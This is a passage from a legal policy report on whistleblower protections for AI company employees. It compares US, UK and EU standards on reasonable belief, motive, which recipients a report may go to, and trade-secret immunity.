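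Many engineers will work on both public and classified systems. A developer may sell the public a model and run a version of it on a classified network, with the same flaw in both. The law should protect an engineer who reports the flaw in the public version, even if an official would prefer that nobody mention it. The government accepted a similar distinction in MacLean's case. It said the statute did not require the TSA to stop an employee from revealing that marshals would miss important flights, as long as he did not specify which ones.

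An engineer who does classified work can also lose her job without her employer formally punishing her. If an agency suspends her clearance, the company can say she can no longer do the work. The AWPA restrains employers, not the government, and courts are very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. But the bill forbids an employer to retaliate "directly or indirectly", which should cover a company that asks the agency to suspend her clearance because of her report. Congress could make this explicit by adding such requests to the list of forbidden acts.

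## What the reporter must believe, and on what evidence

An employee who reports a danger or a security lapse may turn out to be wrong. The model may be less capable than her test suggested, or another team may already have fixed the lapse. A whistleblower law has to settle whether it still protects her, and it can make that depend on any of four things:

- Truth: the breach or danger must really exist.
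- Honest belief: she must think it exists, however weak her reasons are.
- Reasonable belief: she must think it exists, and a reasonable person who knew what she knew could think so too.
- Good motive: she must report it for an acceptable reason, such as protecting the public, and not to get back at a manager.

"Good faith" can mean honest belief or good motive, and statutes that use the phrase often don't say which.

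A law that protects only true reports protects few people, because most employees see only part of the evidence. The Employment Law Group's *Matthew R. Drake v. Agency for International Development* summarises the case of an investigator at the US foreign-aid agency who reported colleagues for drinking on duty. The Merit Systems Protection Board refused to protect him because he could not prove that they were intoxicated. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that he needed only a reasonable belief that they were.

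Most of the laws that might cover an AI employee also require a reasonable belief, in slightly different words.

| Law | What the employee must believe | Does motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| WPA | "Reasonably believes" | No |
| AWPA | "Reasonably believes", unless the report is true | The bill does not say |
| California section 1102.5 and SB 53 | "Reasonable cause to believe" | The texts do not say |
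| Illinois Whistleblower Act | "Good faith belief" | Depends on how courts read "good faith" |
| EU Directive | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the information is true and within the Directive's scope | No, according to its preamble |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Reasonable belief, including that the disclosure is in the public interest | Only for the amount of compensation |

The U.S. Senate text of the AWPA protects employees who report an actual violation or security lapse, as well as those who report conduct they reasonably believe to be one. A true report is therefore protected even if the employee had poor reasons for believing it. Suppose an engineer guesses from office gossip that the company keeps its model weights on an unprotected server. If she is right, the bill protects her. That seems fair, since the agency has learned of a real lapse.

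Illinois's standard is easier to meet than most, at least if "good faith" means honesty. The railroad-safety statute, whose wording Bullock and Arnold present alongside that of the Illinois law, also protects a worker who reports a hazardous condition "in good faith". But it protects a worker who refuses to work because of the hazard only if a reasonable person in his position would conclude that the danger of death or serious injury was imminent.

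AI laws could use a similar two-level rule. An unfounded warning to a supervisor usually does the company little harm, so honest belief should be enough. A report to an agency can expose confidential material and start an investigation even if it is unfounded, which justifies requiring a reasonable belief.

### The disinterested observer

The WPA's test of reasonable belief comes from a dispute about college courses. John White ran off-duty education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 he said that new quality standards for the colleges teaching there were too burdensome and would leave airmen with fewer courses. His supervisor lost confidence in him and moved him to an administrative job. The MSPB held that White reasonably believed he had exposed gross mismanagement, because he was familiar with the programme and other education officers agreed with him.

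The Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999) rejected that reasoning. Agreement among colleagues may be relevant, but the board must also examine the grounds for the belief. The test is whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion from the essential facts the employee knew or could readily have found out. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* compared this with police work, where a court needs to know why officers suspect someone, not just that several of them do. A petition from 50 researchers calling a release dangerous would be weak evidence unless it stated the facts that persuaded them.

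Congress wrote the test into the WPA in 2012. It also removed the 1999 opinion's requirement of "irrefragable proof" to rebut the presumption that officials act properly. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012) notes that "irrefragable" means impossible to refute. Employees can now rebut the presumption with substantial evidence, which may be less than it takes to show that something is more likely than not. An AI law should not create a similar obstacle, such as a presumption that a company that has passed its yearly audit is handling its risks properly.

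Only information available when the employee made the report counts. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Federal Circuit disregarded later studies of the education standards, favourable and unfavourable, except where they reflected what White could have known at the time. An AI company therefore could not defeat a claim with a reassuring test run a month after the report, and an employee could not justify a baseless report by pointing to a later accident. If the company withholds test results from most of its staff, an employee can readily find out less, so a court should expect her to know less.

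The Department of Energy (2020) already applies a reasonable-belief standard to its private contractors, whose work, like AI development, is technical and partly secret. To be protected, the contractors' employees must reasonably believe that they are revealing a substantial and specific danger or certain kinds of wrongdoing.

### When experts disagree

White eventually lost. The court ruled in 2004 that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if the agency's error "is not debatable among reasonable people". White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 took part in the programme, and his own lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree about it.

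Few criticisms of a frontier developer would pass that test, because specialists disagree about most of the important decisions. But the test applies only to reports of mismanagement. The 2004 opinion exempts reports of legal violations, and in *Chambers* Prost exempted reports of danger.

The observer in the WPA's test knows the facts that the employee knew, but the statute does not mention training. A judge without technical knowledge might be alarmed by a result that specialists consider routine, or fail to recognize a serious one. Ganz and Koch recommend asking what a reasonable person "with a similar level of expertise" would believe. Tribunals already consider an employee's training and experience in Sarbanes-Oxley cases.

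Expertise can also count against an employee. The 1999 opinion cites an earlier case in which a bank examiner's experience helped make his claim "untenable". An evaluator who knows that a test produces many false alarms can't reasonably rely on a single positive result. But an office manager who sees the same result on a slide might reasonably take it seriously, if she has no easy way to check it. Protecting the office manager does little harm, because a specialist at the agency can quickly explain the mistake.

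Reasonable belief is harder to judge when the reporter holds a minority view. A researcher who expects advanced models to resist human control can still have a reasonable belief if she describes what a particular model did and why she considers it dangerous, even if most of her colleagues would explain the behaviour differently. But if she would call any advanced model dangerous regardless of its test results, she is reporting a general opinion about AI.

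### How precise the report must be

Tribunals once held securities whistleblowers to a further requirement, that a report under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the violations the act lists. They also required a reasonable belief in an actual violation, according to McGuireWoods' *Department of Labor Ruling Significantly Broadens Whistleblower Protections*. An opinion in *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch* describes the result as something like a pleading standard for messages inside a company, meaning that an employee had to write to her manager almost as a lawyer would write to a court.

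The Labor Department abandoned this approach in the Administrative Review Board's *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011). Two employees of a company that runs drug trials said the company had fired them for complaining about compliance with federal testing rules. The board sent their cases back for further proceedings. According to the National Law Review, the board held that an employee needs only a reasonable belief in a violation, and that Sarbanes-Oxley protects more than complaints about fraud against shareholders.

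Employers' lawyers saw this as a large expansion, but a vague complaint without reasonable grounds would still fail. O'Brien and Keating overstated the change when they wrote, in *New SOX Decision Expands Scope of Protection to General Complaints of Corporate Fraud*, that whistleblowers could now win protection "simply by making general complaints".

Courts could make the same mistake with the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in an AI law. The word "specific" describes the danger, not the wording of the report. Suppose an evaluator writes to her manager, "Same result as in March, and we ship on Thursday." She doesn't mention a weapon or mechanism, but both of them know that in March the model gave detailed help with a nerve agent. A court that looked only at her words would deny her protection, even though people normally write this way at work.

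An AI law should tell courts to read a report as its recipient would have understood it. A report to an agency would still need more detail, because an official who had never heard of the March test would learn nothing from the evaluator's message.

### Report E: an objection to a release

In report E, an employee judges from her knowledge of the work that a planned release is reckless, but she has no single alarming test result. Under the WPA's rule for such objections, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302*, a communication about a lawful, discretionary policy decision is not a "disclosure" unless the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of a listed wrong, such as a substantial and specific danger.

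Congress added the rule in 2012. An association of senior federal managers had worried that the WPA might protect employees who merely disagreed with their superiors' lawful decisions. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs agreed that "general philosophical or policy disagreements" should not qualify. But it wanted to protect evidence of danger even when the danger results from a policy. It required only that the employee reasonably believe the information qualifies for protection.

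The WPA's approach would not protect the employee if she wrote only that the release is reckless, because that is a conclusion. Suppose she adds the facts behind her conclusion. The company has cut safety testing from six weeks to one. Testers found a serious failure in the fourth week of testing each of the last two models. Most of the people who understood the monitoring system have left, and the company has not replaced them. The company's choices were lawful, but together these facts suggest that the new model will reach the public with a failure that nobody has had time to find.

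Whether that is a danger depends on what the earlier failures did. If they let users get help with nerve agents, she has described how people could be hurt and why that is likely. She is only criticising management if the failures made the model book the wrong restaurant. In the nerve agent case, the company would reply that nobody has found such a failure in the new model, so the danger is only potential. The employee could cite the earlier federal case about transporting nuclear weapons, in which the court let a claim proceed even though the change to safety staff had only been proposed. Her case would be respectable but less certain than that of the employee who made report A.

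The AWPA has no exclusion for policy disagreements. Under its danger test, the reporter would need to reasonably believe that the company was failing to respond appropriately, and its decision to shorten testing after two late discoveries would be good evidence of that. SB 53 would also require a link to a catastrophic risk. Illinois law would not require that a disinterested observer could agree with her, but she would still have to honestly believe that there was a specific danger and not just bad management.

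Legislators could protect reports like E more directly by having an AI law cover gross mismanagement, as the WPA does for federal employees, but the category does not suit private companies well. The MSPB defines it as conduct that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to an agency's ability to accomplish its mission. A private company's mission includes making money, so courts would have to review business strategy, and an employee could claim protection for reporting a badly priced product.

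The danger test leaves out some warnings that deserve attention, because an experienced engineer may sense that something is wrong before she can explain why. If the law protected every unexplained judgement in a report to the government, it would cover almost any objection to a launch. But under the two-level rule, she could still safely tell her supervisor that she thought the model was dangerous, as long as she honestly believed it and could identify the danger she feared.

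### Reports that are part of the job

Evaluators and red-teamers report dangers as part of their jobs. In 1998, the Federal Circuit held that the Whistleblower Protection Act did not protect a government inspector who reported farms for breaking conservation plans, because he was doing his normal work. Applied to an AI company, that reasoning would deny protection to the people most likely to find a dangerous capability.

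Congress overturned the ruling in 2012 but also required these employees to prove that the agency had acted with a retaliatory motive. The Senate committee wanted agencies to be able to supervise auditors and investigators, whose managers have to judge them by the reports they write. It also wanted to protect auditors whose agencies punished them for refusing to weaken a report.

The Merit Systems Protection Board limited the extra burden in *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022). Salazar supervised drivers for a veterans' health system in Los Angeles. He reported that a programme had left vehicle keys and fuel cards unsecured, that vehicles were missing and that someone might be using the cards fraudulently. After an investigation, his supervisor received a letter of counselling. The supervisor later put Salazar on a performance plan and proposed removing him. An administrative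 judge rejected Salazar's claim because he had reported the problems as part of his duties and had not proved a retaliatory motive.

The board ordered a new decision. Congress had clarified in 2017 that the extra burden applies only to employees whose principal job is to "regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing", and that was not Salazar's principal job. Most AI evaluators would not fit that description either, because they investigate what models can do, not whether colleagues have misbehaved. A compliance officer who checks whether the company follows its safety framework might fit it.

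California's section 1102.5 protects an employee's reports even if reporting is part of the job. The AWPA does not address this, which leaves room to argue that a routine test report is not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to cover such reports "without heightened scrutiny".

Their proposal is sound, although companies need to manage evaluators. A company should be able to give a poor appraisal to someone who keeps confusing two models in her reports. A court can separate the quality of the work from its message by asking whether the company would have responded the same way to an equally careless report that the model was safe. The AWPA's burdens of proof allow a court to ask this, so evaluators don't need a special burden of proof.

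### Facts that are already known

The Federal Circuit also held, in 2000, that the WPA did not protect disclosures of information already known. Congress overturned that ruling too, and the statute now protects a disclosure even if someone has revealed the information before. The California Supreme Court interpreted section 1102.5 similarly in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), in which a nightclub worker had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. The court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it.

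The AWPA protects "providing information" and does not say whether the information must be new. Excluding known facts would especially weaken the Act's danger test. An evaluator who is the first to warn of a danger may report too early to be protected. If she repeats the warning a month later, the company could argue that she has told it nothing new. Congress should state expressly that the information need not be new.

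Repeated reports are also useful. An agency has better evidence when three employees give the same account than when only one does, and a fifth email about a flaw may be the first to reach someone willing to fix it. The law can still reject a claim from an employee who merely forwards a newspaper article about a model, if the article gives no reasonable grounds for believing there is a danger.

### Motive

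Britain used to protect whistleblowers only if they made their disclosures in good faith, and its courts considered motive when judging good faith. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), a worker who reasonably believed her allegations against her manager lost in the Court of Appeal because she had made them mainly out of personal antagonism.

Under the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, a worker can win even if she made the disclosure in bad faith, but a tribunal may then reduce her compensation by up to 25%. The Act also requires her to reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added that condition because workers had been using whistleblower law for disputes about their own contracts. The condition is less necessary in an AI law that covers only AI dangers, security lapses and AI-related violations.

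The WPA goes further than British law and makes motive irrelevant to whether it protects a disclosure. This is the better rule for AI. An employee may report a flaw because she dislikes her manager, wants AI development to stop or hopes to work for a competitor, but if the model does give users a recipe for a pathogen, the agency still needs to know. A motive test would also give the company's lawyers a reason to search years of her messages for signs of resentment, and many employees whose warnings were ignored will have written something resentful.

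Motive can still be evidence of what a reporter believed. If an engineer messaged a friend that she had invented a test failure to ruin a colleague's launch, the message shows that she did not believe her own report. The AWPA does not mention motive, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers often use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. Adding the WPA's clause on motive would prevent that.

### Mistaken and malicious reports

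A mistaken report may delay a company's release while it answers questions, or lead an agency to assign its few AI specialists to a problem that does not exist. But silence can do far more harm. If checking a report cost everyone involved a total of $200,000, and an accurate report prevented $500 million in damage, checking would pay for itself even if only one report in 2,500 was accurate. No agency could work well at that rate, because its staff would stop taking reports seriously. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to require reasonable grounds, but a law that protected only employees who turned out to be right would lose many valuable warnings.

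A reasonable-belief test already excludes liars, since they do not believe what they report. Federal law also makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something material. The EU Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information and to provide for compensation for the damage.

Other safeguards deal with weak retaliation claims. Under the aviation-safety procedures that the AWPA borrows, the Labor Department does not investigate unless the employee makes an initial showing that her report contributed to the punishment. It can also order an employee who brings a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees. That sum will not deter a well-paid engineer determined to cause trouble, but a much larger one could scare off employees who have honest claims.

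In 2012, the Senate committee considered excluding reports of minor, inadvertent violations as a further safeguard. It decided against this because employees might stay silent for fear that a court would find their report too trivial. Instead, it chose to rely on the reasonable-belief test and watch for abuse. Its bill required the Government Accountability Office to study trends in whistleblower cases and the MSPB to publish yearly figures on claims and their results. An AI law could require the Labor Department to do the same, so that Congress could tighten the standard if unfounded claims became common.

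## Who may receive the report

An employee can have good evidence of a danger that the law covers and still lose her case because she told the wrong person. In 2007 Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's internal audits. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them, because it covers only reports to federal agencies, Congress and people inside the company. They could have relied on the act if they had sent the same information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

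### Three American lists

The table compares the lists that matter most to AI employees. It assumes that each law covers the subject of the report, so only the recipient is in question.

| Recipient | AWPA | SB 53, reports of danger | California section 1102.5, reports of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague who can deal with the problem | Yes, if she reasonably believes he can | Only if he has that authority and is a covered employee himself | Yes, if he has that authority |
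| Any other colleague | No | No | No |
| Federal agency | Yes, if it regulates or enforces the law | Yes | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Newspaper | No | No | No |

The AWPA's range of recipients is broad (Luskin calls it "very broad" in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*), but it has gaps that an AI employee might not expect. The U.S. Senate text covers a "regulatory or law enforcement agency", and the part of government that best understands a model may be neither. The Commerce Department designed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models, not to regulate the companies that make them. An employee who took a test result to the center would have to argue that the department as a whole is a regulatory agency.

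The bill also protects reports to a colleague "working for the employer" who can act on them. A company could argue that an outside board member does not work for it. That would matter to someone like Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says he shared his security memo with OpenAI's directors.

Under SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, the report may go to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", people with authority over the employee, or covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds it unclear whether the law means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This probably makes little difference, because the federal Attorney General is a federal authority and the law separately lets covered employees use the California Attorney General's hotline.

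The doubt about Congress is more serious. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that the law does not define "federal authority" and that the term may exclude members of Congress. It also notes that, oddly, companies must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a catastrophic risk to the same office. If the risk also involves a violation, section 1102.5 protects the employee, because it covers reports to any government agency.

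An engineer should not have to resolve these questions before she makes a report. The AWPA already protects her if she reasonably but wrongly believes that a colleague has authority to act. Congress could apply the same rule to officials, so that she would not lose her job for choosing the wrong agency.

### When only the company knows

The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* shows how a definition can remove protection from people who report only to their employer. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, the company fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers, but not the SEC, about possible breaches of securities law.

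Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but Somers had not used its complaint procedure. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets employees go straight to court, gives them more time to do so and doubles their back pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission". But the act's ban on retaliation also covers disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including reports to a manager.

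The justices followed the definition and ruled 9–0 against Somers, in an opinion by Justice Ginsburg that SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* summarises. Dodd-Frank therefore protects an employee from punishment for telling her manager only if she has also told the SEC.

About 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had reported internally first. The Court cited this figure as a sign that many employees would report both internally and to the SEC, and so qualify for protection. But the figure counts only people who eventually reached the SEC, so it leaves out the employees the ruling hurts, who told a manager, lost their jobs and gave up.

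The ruling may not help companies much either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the narrow reading because it expected fewer expensive lawsuits. But according to the Congressional Research Service, commentators thought employees would now have a reason to go to the SEC before giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

That incentive would be particularly harmful in AI, where the company is usually the only body that can delay a launch or take a model offline within hours. The AWPA avoids this incentive because it defines the "covered individual" it protects by her work, not by whether she has contacted an agency, and lists internal recipients separately. Luskin expects this to encourage a stronger culture of risk management inside companies.

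SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must update the reporter every month. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. This should prevent a manager from suppressing a warning. LawAI doubts that reporters will always stay anonymous, because few employees may have access to the channel and the law does not forbid the company from trying to identify the reporter. For example, if only three people ran a test, the company could probably guess who reported its result.

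SB 53 also lets an employee use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she can sue for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Good faith should be enough for both. Otherwise a company can invite a tentative warning and then lawfully punish the person who gave it.

### A government office for AI reports

In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened a whistleblowing channel that AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the first in the world dedicated to AI. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use the channel. They can report in any official EU language and attach documents. The office can then ask questions through a secure inbox while the reporter stays anonymous, according to the European Commission's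 *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, only three designated staff members receive the reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share her identity with anyone outside. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six at most. AIWI is not a neutral reviewer, because it gave the office limited advice on the channel's policies, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well these safeguards work.

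The channel is open to information about breaches of the AI Act and about other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, but the European whistleblower directive protects only reports of breaches. An employee who used the channel to report a dangerous but lawful activity would have to rely on the office keeping her name secret.

The same is true of most people outside Europe. An engineer in San Francisco may use the channel, but AIWI warns that she would not get EU protection against retaliation. She might use it anyway, because the AI Office has specialists and has been responsible for enforcing the Act since August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

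The Institute for Law & AI proposed something similar for the United States before California enacted SB 53. It wanted any federal AI whistleblower bill to create a hotline or designate an office for reports of AI risks, so that employees would know where to go and reports would reach people able to assess them. It preferred an agency with experience handling sensitive information about AI security, such as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

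States have begun to let AI workers report to their attorneys general. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, launched a portal where AI workers can confidentially report unsafe conduct (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). California uses its Attorney General's existing hotline, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee says takes reports of possible violations of state or federal law. SB 53 added catastrophic risks to what the hotline covers.

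A hotline is of little use if the people who receive its reports cannot act on them. LawAI observes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. So an employee could make report A, about the lawful release of a model that helps with biological weapons, to the Attorney General, as SB 53 provides, and the Attorney General might have no power over the company. Ganz and Koch argue that the belief that nothing will happen deters potential whistleblowers most. They want agencies to have technical experts and to reply within the European deadlines.

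Congress could combine two pending bills. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a reporting channel and the power to act, and the AWPA would protect the employees who report.

### Stepped rules in Britain and the EU

British and European law both protect some employees who go to the press, but only under extra conditions. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, whose rules now form part of the Employment Rights Act, makes the conditions stricter as the audience widens:

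- To her employer, a worker may disclose information that she reasonably believes tends to show a breach of law, a danger to someone's health or safety, or another listed wrong, if she also reasonably believes that disclosure is in the public interest.
- To a regulator on the government's list, she may disclose it if she also reasonably believes that the matter falls within that regulator's field and that the information is substantially true.
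- To anyone else, including a newspaper, she must meet the same standard of truth, must not act for personal gain and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have told the employer or regulator already, or reasonably expect retaliation if she does. If no regulator covers the subject, a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence is enough.

A worker who reports an "exceptionally serious" wrong need not have gone to her employer or a regulator first, though she must still act reasonably. A London evaluator with the evidence in report A could probably rely on this exception, but a tribunal would ask why she chose a newspaper if a regulator could have acted the same day.

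The second step is available only if the government has listed a regulator for the danger being reported. If it hasn't, an employee who gets no answer from her company can only turn to the strictest step.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) lets employees report a breach directly to an authority with the same protection as if they had reported it to their employer first. Member states must still encourage employees to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and the employees see no risk of retaliation. The Directive also gives a report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same status as a report to a national authority.

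Article 15 lets an employee go public if she has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She may also go public if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage would be irreversible, or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

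The deadlines are long for AI. A company has up to three months to give feedback on an internal report, and an authority has three months, or six in justified cases. An employee who reported first to the company and then to the authority could wait about nine months before she could go public on the ground that nobody had acted. In that time, a developer could release a new model and begin replacing it. The exception for imminent danger is therefore the part of Article 15 that matters most for AI. It fits the publication of dangerous model weights well, since the company cannot recall them.

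### Should an American law protect going public?

Two papers published in July 2026 give opposite advice on whether US law should protect disclosure to the public, although Ganz and Koch co-wrote both. In their guide to best practice, Ganz and Koch accept that international standards protect public disclosure of grave danger or unaddressed wrongdoing, but they advise against this protection in the United States because it would be "unprecedented". Gitau and colleagues also call it unprecedented but recommend it for the AWPA. Neither paper explains the difference.

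The claim about precedent is too broad. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" of the wrongs it lists and, apart from its exclusions for secret information, does not limit who may hear it. Teresa Chambers and Robert MacLean both went to reporters, and neither lost protection for that reason.

Both worked for the government, so their cases are weaker precedents for an AI company. The public has a stronger claim to know how its own agencies behave than to see a private firm's research. Most federal statutes for private employees list who may receive a report, and the Boeing decision shows that a court may refuse to add the press. In 1982, however, a federal court in Kansas read the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which has no such list, as protecting an employee who spoke to a newspaper about safety at work. But that was one trial court's ruling, and it concerned hazards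 to workers.

Express protection for private employees who go to the press would be unusual in federal law, but American courts have already judged such disclosures. That greatly weakens the guide's objection that the protection would be new. A better objection would be that public disclosure does more harm than good in AI.

Gitau and colleagues argue that the AWPA forces an employee either to stay within the official channels, even if they plainly do not work, or to go public and lose all protection. They also see public warnings as a lighter alternative to regulation, because companies could innovate freely while employees could still raise the alarm. MacLean's case offers some support, because the news story succeeded where his internal complaints had failed.

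Nobody can take back a public disclosure. An official can close the file on a mistaken report, but a mistaken news story may frighten users and damage the company long after a correction. Publicity is also more useful for some dangers than for others. Families can act on a warning that a chatbot is making vulnerable people ill, but they can do little about a model that helps with biological weapons, except press officials to act.

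The conditions that Gitau and colleagues propose for public disclosure need tightening. They would protect it in any of three situations: an earlier report has not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, the employee reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that using "internal or external channels" would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. They would exclude classified information.

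The third condition could make the other two unnecessary. Many whistleblowers reasonably fear their managers, and read literally, the condition would let an employee go straight to the press because of that fear alone, without trying an agency that would have kept her name secret. Article 15 is more careful because its test depends on the prospects of reporting to an authority. An American version should do the same, protecting a public warning if officials have failed to act, if the employee has good reason to think they will not, or if the danger is too close for them to act in time.

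### Fewer recipients, more subjects

The designated office that the Institute for Law & AI proposes would also make a broad danger test easier for companies to accept. If employees could report only to people able to keep the information secure, legislators would have less reason to limit what employees may report.

Protecting report B, about a model that helps with conventional explosives, would then do the company little harm, because competitors would learn nothing and an official could discard the report if it was wrong. California chose both a fairly short list of recipients and a minimum number of casualties, although the list already removes much of the reason for the minimum.

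The law can therefore use different definitions for different recipients. The two-level rule requires honest belief for a report to a supervisor and reasonable belief for a report to an agency. A third level could protect disclosures to the public, but only if the danger is imminent and serious or officials have failed to deal with a report.

The law should not make one office the only outside recipient, although the Institute suggests that doing so might reassure companies. The office's political superiors may want the model released, or the government may be a customer that uses the model dangerously. Members and committees of Congress should stay on the list as an alternative because the executive branch does not control them.

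A short list of recipients also makes it easier for an employee to pick the wrong one. The Directive requires an authority that cannot deal with a report to pass it securely to one that can, and to tell the employee it has done so. An American law could copy that rule and protect the employee from the moment she sends the report to any government body she reasonably believes can handle it.

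## Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and hazardous details

An employee who reports a real danger to the right official can still face a lawsuit over what her report contains, even if the law bars the company from firing her. Most of what she knows about a frontier model is confidential. Some of it is a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

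### What secrecy protects

A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a better training method loses much of the benefit if a competitor gets the method for free. Trade-secret law therefore encourages research and lets a company share its methods with staff and partners without giving up its rights to them. A federal court in California gave weight to these purposes in *Erhart v BofI* (2017), where a bank sued a former internal auditor for breaking his confidentiality agreement. The judge also cited an older warning that employers who cannot rely on confidentiality will tell their employees less. That would be bad for AI safety, because fewer people would see test results and be able to notice mistakes or report dangers.

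The public has its own interest in secrecy, which only partly overlaps with the company's. A model's step-by-step answer about a pathogen could help someone make one, and a thief with the weights could run a dangerous model without its safeguards. A leaked customer list, by contrast, may cost the company money without endangering anyone. A pathogen protocol is dangerous even if it has no commercial value, but trade-secret law would not restrict its disclosure in that case.

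Secrecy can also protect a fraud. Theranos, whose blood-testing technology did not work, aggressively enforced NDAs against its staff. According to *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal* (2021), the employees had some legal protections, but these were "neither readily accessible nor certain". *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) notes that three whistleblowers came forward anyway. It adds that whistleblowers have rarely harmed a company by revealing trade secrets, and that when they did, the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. That record is only partly reassuring for AI, because probably few of those secrets were as easy to copy, or as useful to a competitor, as the weights of a frontier model.

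### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Until 2016, an employee who gave her employer's secrets to the government had to rely on an exception that judges had developed case by case. Her company could sue her for breaking her NDA even if the information never reached the public, and most employees did not know the exception existed (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Menell (2017), in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, proposed a clearer rule that would let employees pass secrets to a "trusted intermediary" who was already bound to keep them confidential. Congress adopted the idea from an early draft of his article when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016.

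The immunity is in section 1833(b) of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It protects any individual, so both employees and outside evaluators can use it. It covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The disclosure must meet three conditions.

The disclosure must be made "in confidence". An engineer meets this condition by sending a test report through an agency's secure portal, but not by posting it online.

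The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or a lawyer. Before 2016, the statute exempted a report only if the agency had authority over the suspected violation. Congress dropped that requirement, so an engineer who reports to the wrong agency keeps her immunity. The immunity does not cover giving the same secrets to a journalist, an outside researcher or a foreign regulator such as the European Union's AI Office.

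Finally, she must make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The word "solely" was already a problem for the whistleblower in the first reported decision on the immunity. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, removed boxes of documents from its offices in 2016 and gave them to his lawyer, who said they might be evidence for government inquiries. Unum sued him, and a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim because it could not yet tell what the documents contained or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything else. It ordered him and his lawyer to hand everything to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to third parties without permission.

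Menell criticized the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress had granted an immunity because the cost of defending a lawsuit is enough to silence people even if they would win. Once an employee swears she disclosed the documents only for a permitted purpose, he thought, the company should have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. Menell was defending his own design, but his rule is a sensible way to deal with the court's uncertainty, because without it a company can block the immunity for months by alleging a bad purpose.

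Courts have since ruled both ways on the immunity. In 2018 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a drug company's trade-secret claim over disclosures to a lawyer, apparently the first such dismissal. In Argos v. Young, the company alleged that much of what the employee took had nothing to do with the fraud he was reporting, and the court let the claim continue. A Mondaq article called that ruling sound but warned that the immunity would offer little protection if a company could overcome it just by alleging that some documents were irrelevant.

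A separate rule covers secrets in court papers filed under seal. Section 1833(b) does not excuse unlawful access to material, and its immunity applies only to trade-secret law, so the company can still sue for breach of an NDA. The employee must then persuade a court that enforcing the agreement would violate public policy.

### When the danger breaks no law

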